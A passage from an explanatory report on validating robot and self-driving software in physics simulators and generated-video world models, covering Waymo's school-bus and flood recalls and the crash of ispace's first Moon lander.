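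SIMPLER's Pearson correlation averaged 0.402 here, compared with 0.924 in its developers' tests. Those tests used different robots, tasks and policies, including one policy from the very start of training. A simulator validated on one set-up therefore needs checking again on another, though the lower figure doesn't invalidate the original result.

The researchers also compared which changes hurt the policies most. They rescaled each policy's results so that the least harmful change scored 0 and the most harmful scored 1, then averaged over the policies. On the real arm, new objects scored 1.00, layout 0.68, wording 0.24 and visual changes 0.01. The order was the same in REALM, with scores of 1.00, 0.64, 0.47 and 0.00. In VLA-Arena, layout scored 1.00 and new objects only 0.30, so a developer relying on it would have worked on the wrong weakness first. In SIMPLER, visual changes did more harm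 than rewording, the reverse of the result on the real arm.

Hickok also found some agreement in the causes of failure. He compared a policy trained and tested on the real SO-101 with one trained and tested in simulation, over 906 matched attempts each. With familiar objects, most failures on tasks that required precise placement came from putting the right object in the wrong spot (69% in reality and 62% in simulation). With unfamiliar kinds of object, most failures came from choosing the wrong object or failing to grasp it (74% in reality and 93% in simulation). The two policies had different training data, so this comparison can't separate the simulator's effect from differences between the policies.

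A little extra training on REALM's scenes improved its average rank correlation from 0.7 to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, REALM's pattern of weaknesses matched the real one less well than with no extra training, probably because the policies had begun to memorise the simulated tasks. The extra training changes the weights, so a simulated copy of a deployed model is no longer the policy that runs on the real arm unless the developer deploys the retrained version. The developer also needs real results to decide how much extra training to use.

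### How many real trials a 1% failure rate takes

These results support using a validated simulator to choose between policies, at least when the differences are large. A team with 20 versions of a policy can discard the weak ones in simulation and test only the best few on the real arm. Comparing policies with similar success rates still takes many real trials. A team needs about 200 attempts with each policy to have an 80% chance of telling a 90% success rate from an 80% one at the usual 5% significance level. In SO-101 Bench, the agent solved ten simulated layouts that Galaxea 0.5 failed, and failed two that Galaxea 0.5 solved, a statistically significant lead. On the real arm, the corresponding figures were ten and five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

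Deployment raises a different question, because the owner of a robot wants to know how often it will fail. Suppose a developer wants to show that a policy fails less than 1% of the time, and that it completes $n$ independent real attempts without a failure. If the true failure rate were 1%, the probability of such a run would be $0.99^n$. To rule this out with 95% confidence, the developer needs

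$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

That means 299 real attempts in a row without a failure. If one attempt fails, the test needs 473 attempts, and if two fail, it needs 628. The policy's true failure rate also has to be well below 1% for it to have a fair chance of passing. A policy with a 0.5% failure rate has only a 22% chance of completing 299 attempts without a failure, and one with a 0.1% failure rate has a 74% chance.

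The robot-arm studies used far fewer trials. At the same level of confidence, even a policy that succeeded in all 15 of its DREAM trials could have a true failure rate as high as 18%. For 45 successes out of 45 in SO-101 Bench, the upper limit would be 6.4%.

Running 299 attempts is practical for one task at one table. At the pace of VIRAL's humanoid, which needed about 20 seconds per cycle, they would take less than two hours, not counting any time spent resetting the scene. But a developer who wanted the same assurance separately for ten kinds of object in each of ten rooms would need 29,900 attempts, all without a failure.

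Simulated attempts can't make up for a shortage of real ones on their own. A million of them would measure the failure rate in the simulator very precisely, but the developer would still have to know how far that rate differs from the real one. In SO-101 Bench, even the policy with the smallest gap did 9 points worse on the real arm than in simulation, a gap nine times the failure rate the developer is trying to rule out.

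## Testing robots inside generated video

A learned world model generates a robot's next camera images from earlier images and the robot's actions, so nobody has to specify the shape, weight and friction of every object, as they would for a physics simulator. Google DeepMind tested robot policies inside video from such a model and compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on real robot arms (*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025).

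### Frame, action, frame

DeepMind's simulator is a version of Veo 2, a text-to-video model, that the team trained further on recordings of robots. It takes an image of the scene and a list of upcoming arm positions and generates the frames that would follow. The robot, a two-armed ALOHA 2, has one camera above the table, one at the side and one on each wrist. The team tiled the four views into a single picture so that Veo generates them together and keeps them consistent with each other.

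A test begins with a real image from each camera. The policy receives these images and a written instruction, and outputs its movements for up to the next second. Veo generates the frames for those movements, the policy reacts to the generated frames, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. Human evaluators watch the video and mark it as a success or a failure.

In this closed-loop test, Veo generates all the camera input after the first frame. A physics simulation stores a cup's coordinates, so the cup still exists when the gripper hides it. Veo stores no coordinates, so when the cup comes back into view, the model has to generate it again from what it retains of earlier frames, and it may generate a different cup or none.

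### Eight policies and 80 set-ups

Choromanski and colleagues tested eight versions of one policy, Gemini Robotics On-Device, on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into the top pocket of a lunch bag. They used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some instructions contained spelling mistakes or were in another language.

The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately. Its success rates were lower than the real ones but correlated strongly with them. If each version ran once on each combination, a real success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The comparison can therefore distinguish a good version from a mediocre one, but not two versions that are nearly equal.

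The team then changed the scenes, which takes much less work with generated images than with a physics simulator. Given a typed description, an image editor added a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object to the overhead picture. Another version of Veo generated the three remaining views to match. To check the predictions, the team recreated the edited scenes with real objects and ran five of the policies in them.

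For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would reduce its performance the least, the cloth more, and a new object to pick up the most. Pearson's correlation was 0.86, and the MMRV, which measures misordering, was 0.06. The correlation is not significant at the 5% level, because with only four kinds of change it would have to exceed 0.95. The videos also showed that many of the failures with new objects happened because the policy reached for a more familiar object. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana.

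### Scissors on a laptop

Choromanski and colleagues also used edited scenes to look for unsafe behaviour. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept only the proposed scenes with a hazard that the robot could recognise only by considering both the image and the instruction. In one scene, a person's hand was near a red block, and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" In the generated video, the gripper touched the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The team repeated both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

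These are good results for a method that doesn't risk injuring anyone. But in both cases, the robot's movement already made the danger clear. Veo had to show the hand and the scissors well enough for the policy to react to them, but it didn't have to predict correctly whether the screen would crack. Two confirmed examples also don't establish how many hazards the simulator missed or how many of its other warnings were false.

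The researchers acknowledge that Veo still has trouble simulating contact, especially with small objects. In one example, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. The videos are also limited to eight seconds, which is too short for many household tasks. The researchers describe consistent video of a minute or more as a future goal.

### A simulator trained on six hours of play

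A much smaller model can run for longer if it only has to simulate one task. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate model for each task on about 600 recordings of an ALOHA robot playing with the objects, which took one person around six hours to collect. The mug-grasping model is 176 megabytes and can run for more than ten minutes, generating 15 frames per second on a single consumer graphics card, at a resolution of only 128 by 128 pixels.

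The model compresses each image, predicts the next compressed image from recent ones and the robot's actions, and expands the result into a full-size image. Each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors can build up. The researchers therefore added a little noise to the earlier images during training so that the model learned to continue from slightly wrong input.

They tested four kinds of policy at various stages of training on four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, threading a rope through clips, putting a mug on a plate and sweeping up a pile. Each policy started from the same 20 positions in the simulator and on the real robot. Simulator and real-robot scores were strongly correlated on every task. The simulator scores tended to be slightly higher, except in block pushing, whereas Veo's scores were too low.

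The 20 starting positions came from the same distribution as the simulator's training data, so the results provide little evidence about how it performs in unfamiliar scenes. The strong correlations for rope and loose piles are more impressive because these materials are hard for conventional physics engines to simulate. Wang and colleagues claim that their simulator reproduces real dynamics better than conventional ones because it learned from a real robot, but they compared its accuracy only with that of other video models.

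They also trained policies on 100 demonstrations that people had performed inside the simulator, and compared them with policies trained on 100 real ones. Two methods had similar average scores, with 87.9% for simulated demonstrations against 90.3% for real ones, and 76.2% against 73.6%. The third, π0.5, scored 73.1% with simulated demonstrations and 88.8% with real ones, a gap of almost 16 points. The researchers describe performance as comparable overall, which overstates the result for π0.5.

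### Waymo's elephant and its flooded street

Waymo announced its own world model in February 2026. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive environments, and it produces both camera images and lidar data. Engineers can control it by giving driving commands, rearranging the road and traffic, or typing a description. It can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into the same scene as a Waymo car's sensors would capture it.

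Waymo generates video mainly to simulate events that its cars have rarely or never recorded. A spokeswoman told Transport Topics that traditional driving simulators are limited by the data a company collects on the road. Waymo's published examples include a tornado, an elephant, a lion, a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex, and a suburban cul-de-sac "completely submerged in stagnant flood water with floating furniture".

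Waymo published no accuracy figures with these examples, and The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Waymo does claim that the model keeps "good realism and consistency" on routes far from the recorded one, where reconstructions from photographs break down. But a test should be judged by its reliability rather than its realism. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, argues that developers must be able to rank and reject policies from generated runs as they would from real ones.

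Waymo could measure this on drives kept out of the model's training data. It could generate each drive from its first few frames, then compare the images, the lidar readings and the software's reactions with the recorded ones. That would work for ordinary traffic, but there are few recordings of floods, and presumably none of lions, to compare with.

Lidar makes the flood even harder to simulate. Genie 3 was trained on video, which contains no laser measurements, and Waymo trained it further to generate lidar data. If that training used Waymo's own drives, most of the measurements came from dry streets. Still water can reflect laser pulses away from the sensor, so a generator that extrapolates from dry asphalt could produce a convincing image of a flood with the wrong lidar data.

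The flooded cul-de-sac scene doesn't show that Waymo's software could handle real floods. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road two months later, detected that the water might be impassable and continued at reduced speed. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused service in the city in November after several cars could not get through flooded streets. Waymo did not say in its announcement how its software behaved in the generated flood, or whether engineers used such scenes as a pass-or-fail test.

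### Grasps that never happened

The most serious fault in a test on generated video is a false success. Suppose the gripper closes two centimetres to the left of a cup. The generator has learned from recordings in which the cup usually rises after the gripper closes, so it may show the cup rising anyway. The evaluator records a success, and nobody has a reason to repeat the test on the real arm. If a pedestrian vanishes from a generated street, the car drives on and passes the test. An object that appears from nowhere is less dangerous, because it tends to cause a failure that an engineer will investigate.

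Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, call the tendency to show success after a faulty action "optimism bias". They took successful robot movements and introduced faults such as a weak grip, an early release or a tilted wrist. They then checked whether 12 video models showed the resulting failure. These are some of the scores out of 100:

| Model | Completes the task after correct actions | Shows failure after faulty actions |
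|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 14.0 | 48.7 |
| The same, after extra training on successes | 92.0 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | 18.0 | 12.8 |
| The same, after extra training on successes | 92.0 | 12.8 |
| Cosmos-GR1, controlled by arm commands | 54.0 | 15.4 |
| Cosmos-GR1, controlled by text | 76.0 | 30.8 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni, controlled by text | 100.0 | 35.9 |
| Wan 2.1, controlled by text | 58.0 | 87.2 |

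Extra training on successful runs made the smaller DreamDojo much better at completing tasks but worse at showing failures. Before that training, the larger version was no better at showing failures than the smaller one. The text-controlled models had an easier task in one respect, because their instructions described the fault in words. A simulator for testing policies usually gets only the arm's movements and must predict from them that the grasp will miss.

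The two columns can't be on the same scale. The larger DreamDojo completed 18% of tasks after correct actions, so it is very unlikely to have completed 87% after faulty ones. The failure score seems to depend partly on whether the two videos look alike. If so, a low score may mean that the model didn't respond to the fault, even if its video didn't show a clean success. The scores also came from automated judges, although these agreed with human experts more than 85% of the time. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but a simulator that barely responds to a faulty grasp is unfit for testing.

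Yang and colleagues blame the training data. Robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations, and developers often filter out the failures. In their proposed explanation, a model combines what usually happens in a scene with what the particular action implies:

$$p(\text{video} \mid \text{scene, action}) \propto p_{\text{prior}}(\text{video} \mid \text{scene}) \times p_{\text{residual}}(\text{video} \mid \text{scene, action})$$

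For example, if 95% of recorded grasps in similar scenes succeed, the first factor favours success by 19 to 1. Suppose the gripper's position favours failure by 10 to 1. Multiplying the two gives odds of 19 to 10 for success, so the model shows a successful grasp in about 66% of its videos, even though the real gripper would miss. If the position favoured failure by 100 to 1, the share would fall to 16%. The rarer a failure is in the training data, the stronger the evidence from the action must be for the model to show it.

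### Training a generator to show failures

Developers can reduce the problem without recording thousands of failed grasps. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) altered recorded arm movements so that some grasps would miss, then had their video model generate the results. They had no real video of the altered movements for comparison, but people can often see that a generated result is impossible, such as an object rising with nothing holding it. The researchers trained a second network on human judgments of such defects and used its scores to train the video model.

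In 160 tests with altered movements, human judges found faulty interactions in 48.12% of the videos before this training and 6.25% after it. The share of videos with defective objects, including ones that disappeared or doubled, fell from 31.88% to 3.12%. A competing model, GE-Sim 2.0, already had faulty interactions in 7.50% of its videos, so the problem varies a lot between generators.

This training rewards plausible videos, which are not always correct. If the gripper hides the cup, videos of a successful grasp and of a miss may both look plausible. Li and colleagues acknowledge that when the view is blocked, their method may reward an outcome that looks right but is physically wrong.

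Another test measured how closely the success rates in DreamTrue's generated videos matched the correct rates. Four policies supplied 240 movement sequences for three two-armed tasks, and people judged the resulting videos. The average error in the success rates was 7.08 percentage points, compared with 12.92 for a baseline model. But the correct rates came from a physics simulator, not a real robot, and DreamTrue's training data included recordings from that simulator. The test was also open-loop, meaning the movements were fixed in advance, so it didn't show what happens when a policy reacts to a flawed frame and the next frame builds on that reaction.

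### How a good ranking can hide invented successes

The baseline's errors in the DreamTrue test show why rankings and correlations can miss the fault. Let $s$ be a policy's real success rate, $b$ the share of real failures that the generator shows as successes, and $c$ the share of real successes that it shows as failures. The success rate in the generated videos is then

$$S = s(1-c) + (1-s)\,b = b + s(1-b-c)$$

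If $b$ and $c$ are the same for every policy and add up to less than 1, this is a rising straight line. The generator then ranks all the policies correctly, with a perfect correlation, even if it turns a third of failures into successes.

Li and colleagues fitted the line $S = 0.087 + 0.919s$ to the baseline's results. According to this fit, the baseline turned about 9% of failures into successes and almost no successes into failures, so its overestimate was largest for policies that mostly failed. The researchers also saw missed grasps become completed ones in the videos.

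Veo's low success rates don't rule out invented successes either. Suppose a policy succeeds 60% of the time on the real robot, and the generator turns 30% of the successes into failures and 10% of the failures into successes. The measured rate would be 46%, which is below the true rate despite the invented successes. To detect them, a tester has to compare individual runs, as Hickok did with the SO-101 arm, and count how often the video shows a success where the real robot fails, and how often it shows the reverse.

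In practice $b$ probably isn't constant. A generator trained on thousands of clips of dropped cups and only one of a child running into the road may show the cups correctly but not the child. A developer who measures $b$ on common failures will then underestimate it for rare ones. *HaWMPO* (2026) describes a network that scores short pieces of generated video for reliability, so that training can give less weight to the less reliable ones. But the network was trained by comparing generated video with recordings, so it too is likely to be least reliable where recordings are scarce.

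### The case against physics simulators

Developers of world models reply that physics simulators also fail on unusual events. Choromanski and colleagues point out that these simulators model liquids, soft objects and people poorly, and that matching a simulator's images to a real scene can take months of expert work. Many rare events are missing from physics simulators because nobody has built them.

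The tests with SimFoundry and SO-101 Bench support part of this reply, because simulated success rates were far from the real ones even for ordinary objects on a table. Success rates from a physics engine therefore also need to be checked against real trials.

But a physics engine's errors are easier to find and correct. Hickok, for example, could correct the weight of his simulated bin by changing one number. A video model has no such number to change when it invents a grasp, so the remedy is more training, which may change the model's behaviour elsewhere. A physics engine's equations also don't depend on how often an event appears in a dataset, so a released cup will fall even if every recorded robot held on to its cup. By contrast, none of the 12 video models in Yang and colleagues' tests scored above 25.5 out of 100 on simple laws of motion, such as those for falling and bouncing. Errors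 in tracking objects through the video may have lowered the scores, however.

None of these studies ran the same policies in a video generator, in a carefully tuned physics simulator and on a real robot, so they don't show whether the generator or the simulator is more accurate for rare events. That probably depends on what the tester wants to know. When the question is whether a robot will reach past a hand or a car will brake for an elephant, the images mainly have to be good enough for the software to react normally, and Veo's results suggest that a generator can produce such images. Whether a car can stop on snow or get through 30 centimetres of water depends on the physics, and there is little evidence that a video generator gets that right.

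A simulator can also combine a generative model with a conventional physics engine. Lu and colleagues argue that video models lack the explicit geometry and physics that precise robot planning needs. Their system, WorldComposer, uses a generative model to turn photographs of rooms into training scenes and a physics engine to move the objects in them. They report that results in simulation correlate strongly with real ones. A cup in such a scene can't vanish when the gripper hides it from view, but someone still has to specify its weight and friction.

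## Waymo's school-bus and flooded-road recalls

In December 2025 Waymo filed a recall because its robotaxis had driven past stopped school buses. In May 2026 it filed another because the robotaxis might not stop for deep water on faster roads. Waymo had generated a similar hazard, a flooded street, with its world model in February. A software recall formally notifies the regulator of a safety defect and doesn't require taking the cars to a garage. No official document attributes either defect to testing in simulation, and the documents contain very little about how Waymo tested its repairs.

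### Violations on the bus cameras

On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove down its left side, past the extended stop arm, while students were getting off. The agency learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

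The Atlanta incident prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from the cameras that all 519 of its buses carry to catch drivers who pass illegally. Its bus drivers had not reported any problem with Waymo, according to the district's assistant police chief in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. But the cameras had recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that Atlanta's schools counted six more violations.

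Waymo also detected the problem through its own monitoring, according to the account it filed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The first known event was also on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and identified a cause.

### A rule about getting out of the way

Waymo's software includes features that stop the car from blocking "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road. The features had been in place for some time before the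 release without causing this behaviour.

In this account the perception software had recognised the bus, since the car was already stopping or had stopped. The error came from combining a new prediction method with an old decision rule, and tests of either one alone could easily have missed it. Log replay might have caught it. A recording can't react to the car, but that doesn't matter while the car should be standing still, so an open-loop test would show the software commanding the car to move. But the recording would have to cover the whole wait, because the software would pass a test that ended once the car had stopped. Waymo doesn't mention in its filing whether the August release went through such a test.

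The explanation doesn't cover all the incidents. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, the earliest from 25 September, so at least seven of Austin's 19 violations fall outside it. Some of the Atlanta cases go back to May, before the August release. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the Austin district's buses, told School Transportation News (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*) that some of the cars had passed without stopping first. That could mean the software failed to recognise the bus or its signals, but Waymo's filing gives no cause for these other cases.

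### What "successful validation" covered

On 30 October a Waymo safety committee decided to release a correction ahead of the normal schedule. The corrected software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over waiting for a bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In its filing with NHTSA, Waymo describes the testing only as "successful validation", without specifying whether engineers used simulation, replayed recordings or a closed course, how many bus encounters they tested, or what counted as a pass. Waymo released the update to the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November, which would have let it watch the first cars before updating the rest.

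Waymo told the Austin district on 5 November, the day the rollout began, that software updates were in place to resolve the problem. The district's lawyer replied on 20 November, in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that five of the 19 violations had happened since that assurance. In one, a Waymo car passed a school bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The lawyer demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law, but Waymo refused.

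Those five violations are weaker evidence against the update than they seem. The last happened on 14 November, three days before the rollout ended, so some or all of the cars involved may still have been running the old software. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) says the five came after the update without mentioning that the rollout was unfinished.

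By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, five more than in its letter. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least four since the 17 November update, and quotes a Waymo spokesperson who saw "material improvement". Allowing for holidays, five violations in about five and a half school weeks is 0.9 a week, compared with 1.5 a week before the update. But even if the update had changed nothing, there would be about a one in six chance of seeing five or fewer violations in that time, so the Austin counts are too small to show whether it helped.

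On 24 November, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had stopped driving at the requested times, whether it had a suitable correction and whether it would file a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on 2 December to file one. The notice, dated 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

### Four hours in a car park

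In early December Hafezizadeh offered Waymo buses and a car park for further tests. Waymo brought two cars, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. He told School Transportation News that his staff spent four hours doing whatever Waymo's team asked. If the cars saved their sensor data, as test cars normally do, Waymo could test every later version of its software on the recording.

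Waymo says its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week, so it had little need for the session just to collect more recordings. But in a staged session, engineers know exactly when the lights were flashing and can repeat the same approach with the lights off and the stop arm folded in. The two recordings then differ in little except the signals, so they are well suited to checking whether the perception software recognises an active bus. Using several makes of bus helps because the shape and position of the lights can vary.

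Such a recording is less useful for testing the decision to stay stopped. Waymo's defect appeared when the software classified the car as blocking somebody, which depends on lanes, other traffic and whether the bus seems about to leave. A car park has no through traffic or proper lanes. The legal duty to stop also depends on the road. In Texas, oncoming drivers must stop on an undivided street but not on a road with separate carriageways.

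The Atlanta car approached from the right, and from that side the body of a school bus can hide the stop arms on its left. Staff can stage that angle if they think of it, but they would also need lorries, parked cars and queues to reproduce all the ways a signal can be hidden for a few seconds. Four hours on one day also cover only a small range of weather and sunlight.

Children are the hardest part to stage. No responsible tester would send a child running in front of a moving robotaxi, and adult volunteers are taller and know what is about to happen. Dummies don't do what a child might, such as turn back for a dropped bag. Engineers could add simulated children to the recordings, but the software would then be reacting to fabricated input that somebody has to check for accuracy.

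Hafezizadeh said that Waymo cars committed another two or three violations after the session. It is unclear whether Waymo had changed its software in response to the recordings by then, so these violations don't show that the recordings were useless. At least one of the violations also had a cause that a car-park recording would be unlikely to reveal.

### The remote worker who answered "No"

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped to pick up students, according to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street has two lanes each way, a turning lane and no divider. An empty Waymo car heading east was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.

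Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo car's software sent a question to a remote assistance worker, who can advise a driverless car from elsewhere: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went by in the lane to the right of the Waymo car. The worker, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, five of them driven by people, and nobody crashed.

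The worker's answer was wrong, but the preliminary report doesn't explain why. It doesn't describe the images the worker received or how much time the worker had to study them. Poor video, a badly timed view of a flashing light and carelessness would each need a different remedy.

Perception may also have contributed. The software had enough evidence of a school bus to stop the car, but then requested human confirmation of the signals. Either its confidence in them was low, or Waymo requires human confirmation in such cases regardless of the software's confidence. If confidence was low, better perception would have made the request unnecessary.

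The third part was the decision rule, which let the car proceed on one remote worker's answer. A more cautious rule would keep the car waiting while its cameras still detected an extended stop arm, or would ask a second worker. This would usually add only a short delay, and leaving too early can endanger a child. But the software can't ignore remote workers altogether, because a car that mistakes a parked bus for a loading one could then block a street for hours.

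If the remote worker's answer set the car moving, the November correction would not have prevented this, because it addressed a different reason for driving on. A replay could also miss the problem, because the tester has to supply the remote worker's answer, and if that answer is correct, the software waits and passes. Waymo would have to include wrong answers at a realistic rate. For example, if its cars met 3,000 school buses a week, sent a question in a tenth of those cases and got a wrong answer to 1% of those questions, they would receive three wrong answers a week, even with perfect software.

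The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It is also examining similar Austin incidents, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route. CBS News reported in January that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months.

### The recall query and Waymo's reply

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The agency found that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was fully deployed, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post based on the filing, adds that the agency kept the total confidential. A recall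 query is a set of questions, not a finding that the remedy failed, but it can lead to a new or wider recall.

The cars may have improved even though most of the incidents came after the remedy. Austin's school term had run for 13 weeks when Waymo finished the update, and about 35 school weeks followed before the query opened. If NHTSA counted incidents over that whole period, most would fall after the update even if the weekly rate had dropped by 60%. If it stopped counting in the spring, the same majority would look much worse for Waymo. Outsiders can't tell which case applies without the incident dates and the total.

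Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behaviour around school buses" and had received no citations since March 2026. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* reports that the company will answer NHTSA's questions and favours further discussion of how recalls should work for driving software that changes over time.

Waymo's statement about citations, if correct, is good evidence of progress. At the autumn 2025 rate of 1.5 a week, Austin would have recorded around 30 citations in the roughly 21 school weeks between April and early November. But a car can pass a bus illegally without receiving a citation, especially where buses have no cameras. The statement also implies that citations continued for up to four months after Waymo declared the update complete, so the improvement may have come from later changes, which Waymo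 doesn't identify in the statement.

Waymo has defended its record by comparing it with that of human drivers. In December it claimed that the November update had raised performance "to a level better than human drivers in this important area", according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. In January its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that the company was confident its safety performance around school buses was "superior to human drivers" and that none of the events had involved a collision. He had said in December that Waymo's cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do, but that figure covers all driving, not school-bus encounters specifically.

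None of these statements includes the rate at which Waymo cars pass stopped buses, but the Austin figures allow a rough check. The district now records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, or about 195 in each of 36 school weeks. Before the update, Waymo cars made 1.5 a week, or about one in every 130. That would match the average driver's rate if Waymo cars were also one in 130 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, but the district's figures don't include that share.

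Five human drivers passed the bus on East Oltorf Street, so Waymo is right that people set a low standard. But average human driving is a poor target for software that can be programmed to wait every time, because the average includes drivers who knowingly break the law and pay the fine.

### Slowing for deep water

In the flooded-road incident of 20 April 2026, the perception software also worked, and the car detected the water before driving on. The resulting recall covered 3,791 vehicles with software from two generations going back to March 2022. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports the regulator's concern that driving into a flooded road can lead to loss of control and a crash.

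Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises* places the flooded-road incident in San Antonio, Texas, and mentions the danger of the water carrying a car away. Head Topics is a news aggregator, and the article misreports the remote worker's question in the January incident, so its other details may be unreliable. Waymo's recall notice to NHTSA includes neither the city nor what happened to the car after it entered the water.

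The notice also leaves the cause field blank, so it is unclear why the software would slow but not stop on faster roads. This is possibly because an abrupt stop in fast traffic can cause a rear-end collision, while most standing water is shallow enough to drive through. Cameras and lidar are also bad at measuring the depth of muddy water. A rule that only slows the car when the depth is uncertain may work well in ordinary rain but fail in a flood.

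Waymo restricted its service on the day of the incident, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. The notice describes this as a limit on where and when the cars may drive, though Fox Business calls it an interim software update. In early May, Waymo was still developing the final remedy. The notice doesn't mention any testing of the restrictions, and a change made on the same day can't have been tested for long.

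Keeping cars away from floods avoids relying on how they behave in one, but it works only if Waymo can predict where the water will be. The San Francisco streets where its cars got stuck that November may also have been slower than the roads covered by the recall, in which case the restrictions would not have applied there.

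## Landers and a helicopter that could not be tested where they flew

Waymo can try new software on the streets where its cars will carry passengers, but a Moon lander's complete landing system first operates in real conditions during the landing itself. No place on Earth combines the Moon's gravity, vacuum and terrain, and each lander makes only one descent. The Japanese company ispace attempted landings in April 2023 and June 2025, and both landers crashed. NASA's Mars helicopter, Ingenuity, made 72 flights, although its engineers could only partly reproduce Martian conditions on Earth.

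### Five kilometres above the Moon

The first ispace lander began its descent from an altitude of about 100 kilometres on 26 April 2023. Its computer calculated its altitude from the acceleration and rotation sensed by an inertial measurement unit, and a laser rangefinder separately measured the distance to the ground. SpaceNews reports that the two altitudes had converged during the descent, as they should. Then the lander crossed the rim of Atlas crater, its intended landing site, and the rangefinder's altitude reading rose by three kilometres.

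jatan.space's *Moon Monday #129* points out that the new reading was correct because the ground had dropped away. But the software had a filter that rejected any altitude reading too far from its own estimate. ispace (2023) explains that the filter was meant to keep the lander stable if the sensor failed. The software treated the jump as a sensor fault and ignored the rangefinder from then on.

At the scheduled landing time the lander was upright and descending at less than 1 metre per second, as planned for touchdown. Its estimated altitude was zero, but it was actually about five kilometres above the surface. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Crash of Private Japanese Moon Lander Blamed on Software* gives an estimated impact speed of more than 100 metres per second. That is plausible, since an object falling five kilometres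 in lunar gravity would reach about 127 metres per second.

The crater rim accounts for only three of the five kilometres of error, and ispace doesn't explain the other two. Some of that remainder may be drift in the inertial estimate, which the rangefinder was no longer correcting.

### How a filter rejects a correct reading

A common filter of this kind compares the surprise in a reading with the error that engineers expect. If $\hat h$ is the estimated altitude and $z$ the measured one, it calculates

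$$d = \frac{|z - \hat h|}{\sqrt{\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_z^2}}$$

where $\sigma_h$ is the typical error of the estimate and $\sigma_z$ that of the rangefinder. A typical rule rejects the reading if $d$ is greater than 3. The following numbers are invented, because ispace's analysis doesn't include its filter settings.

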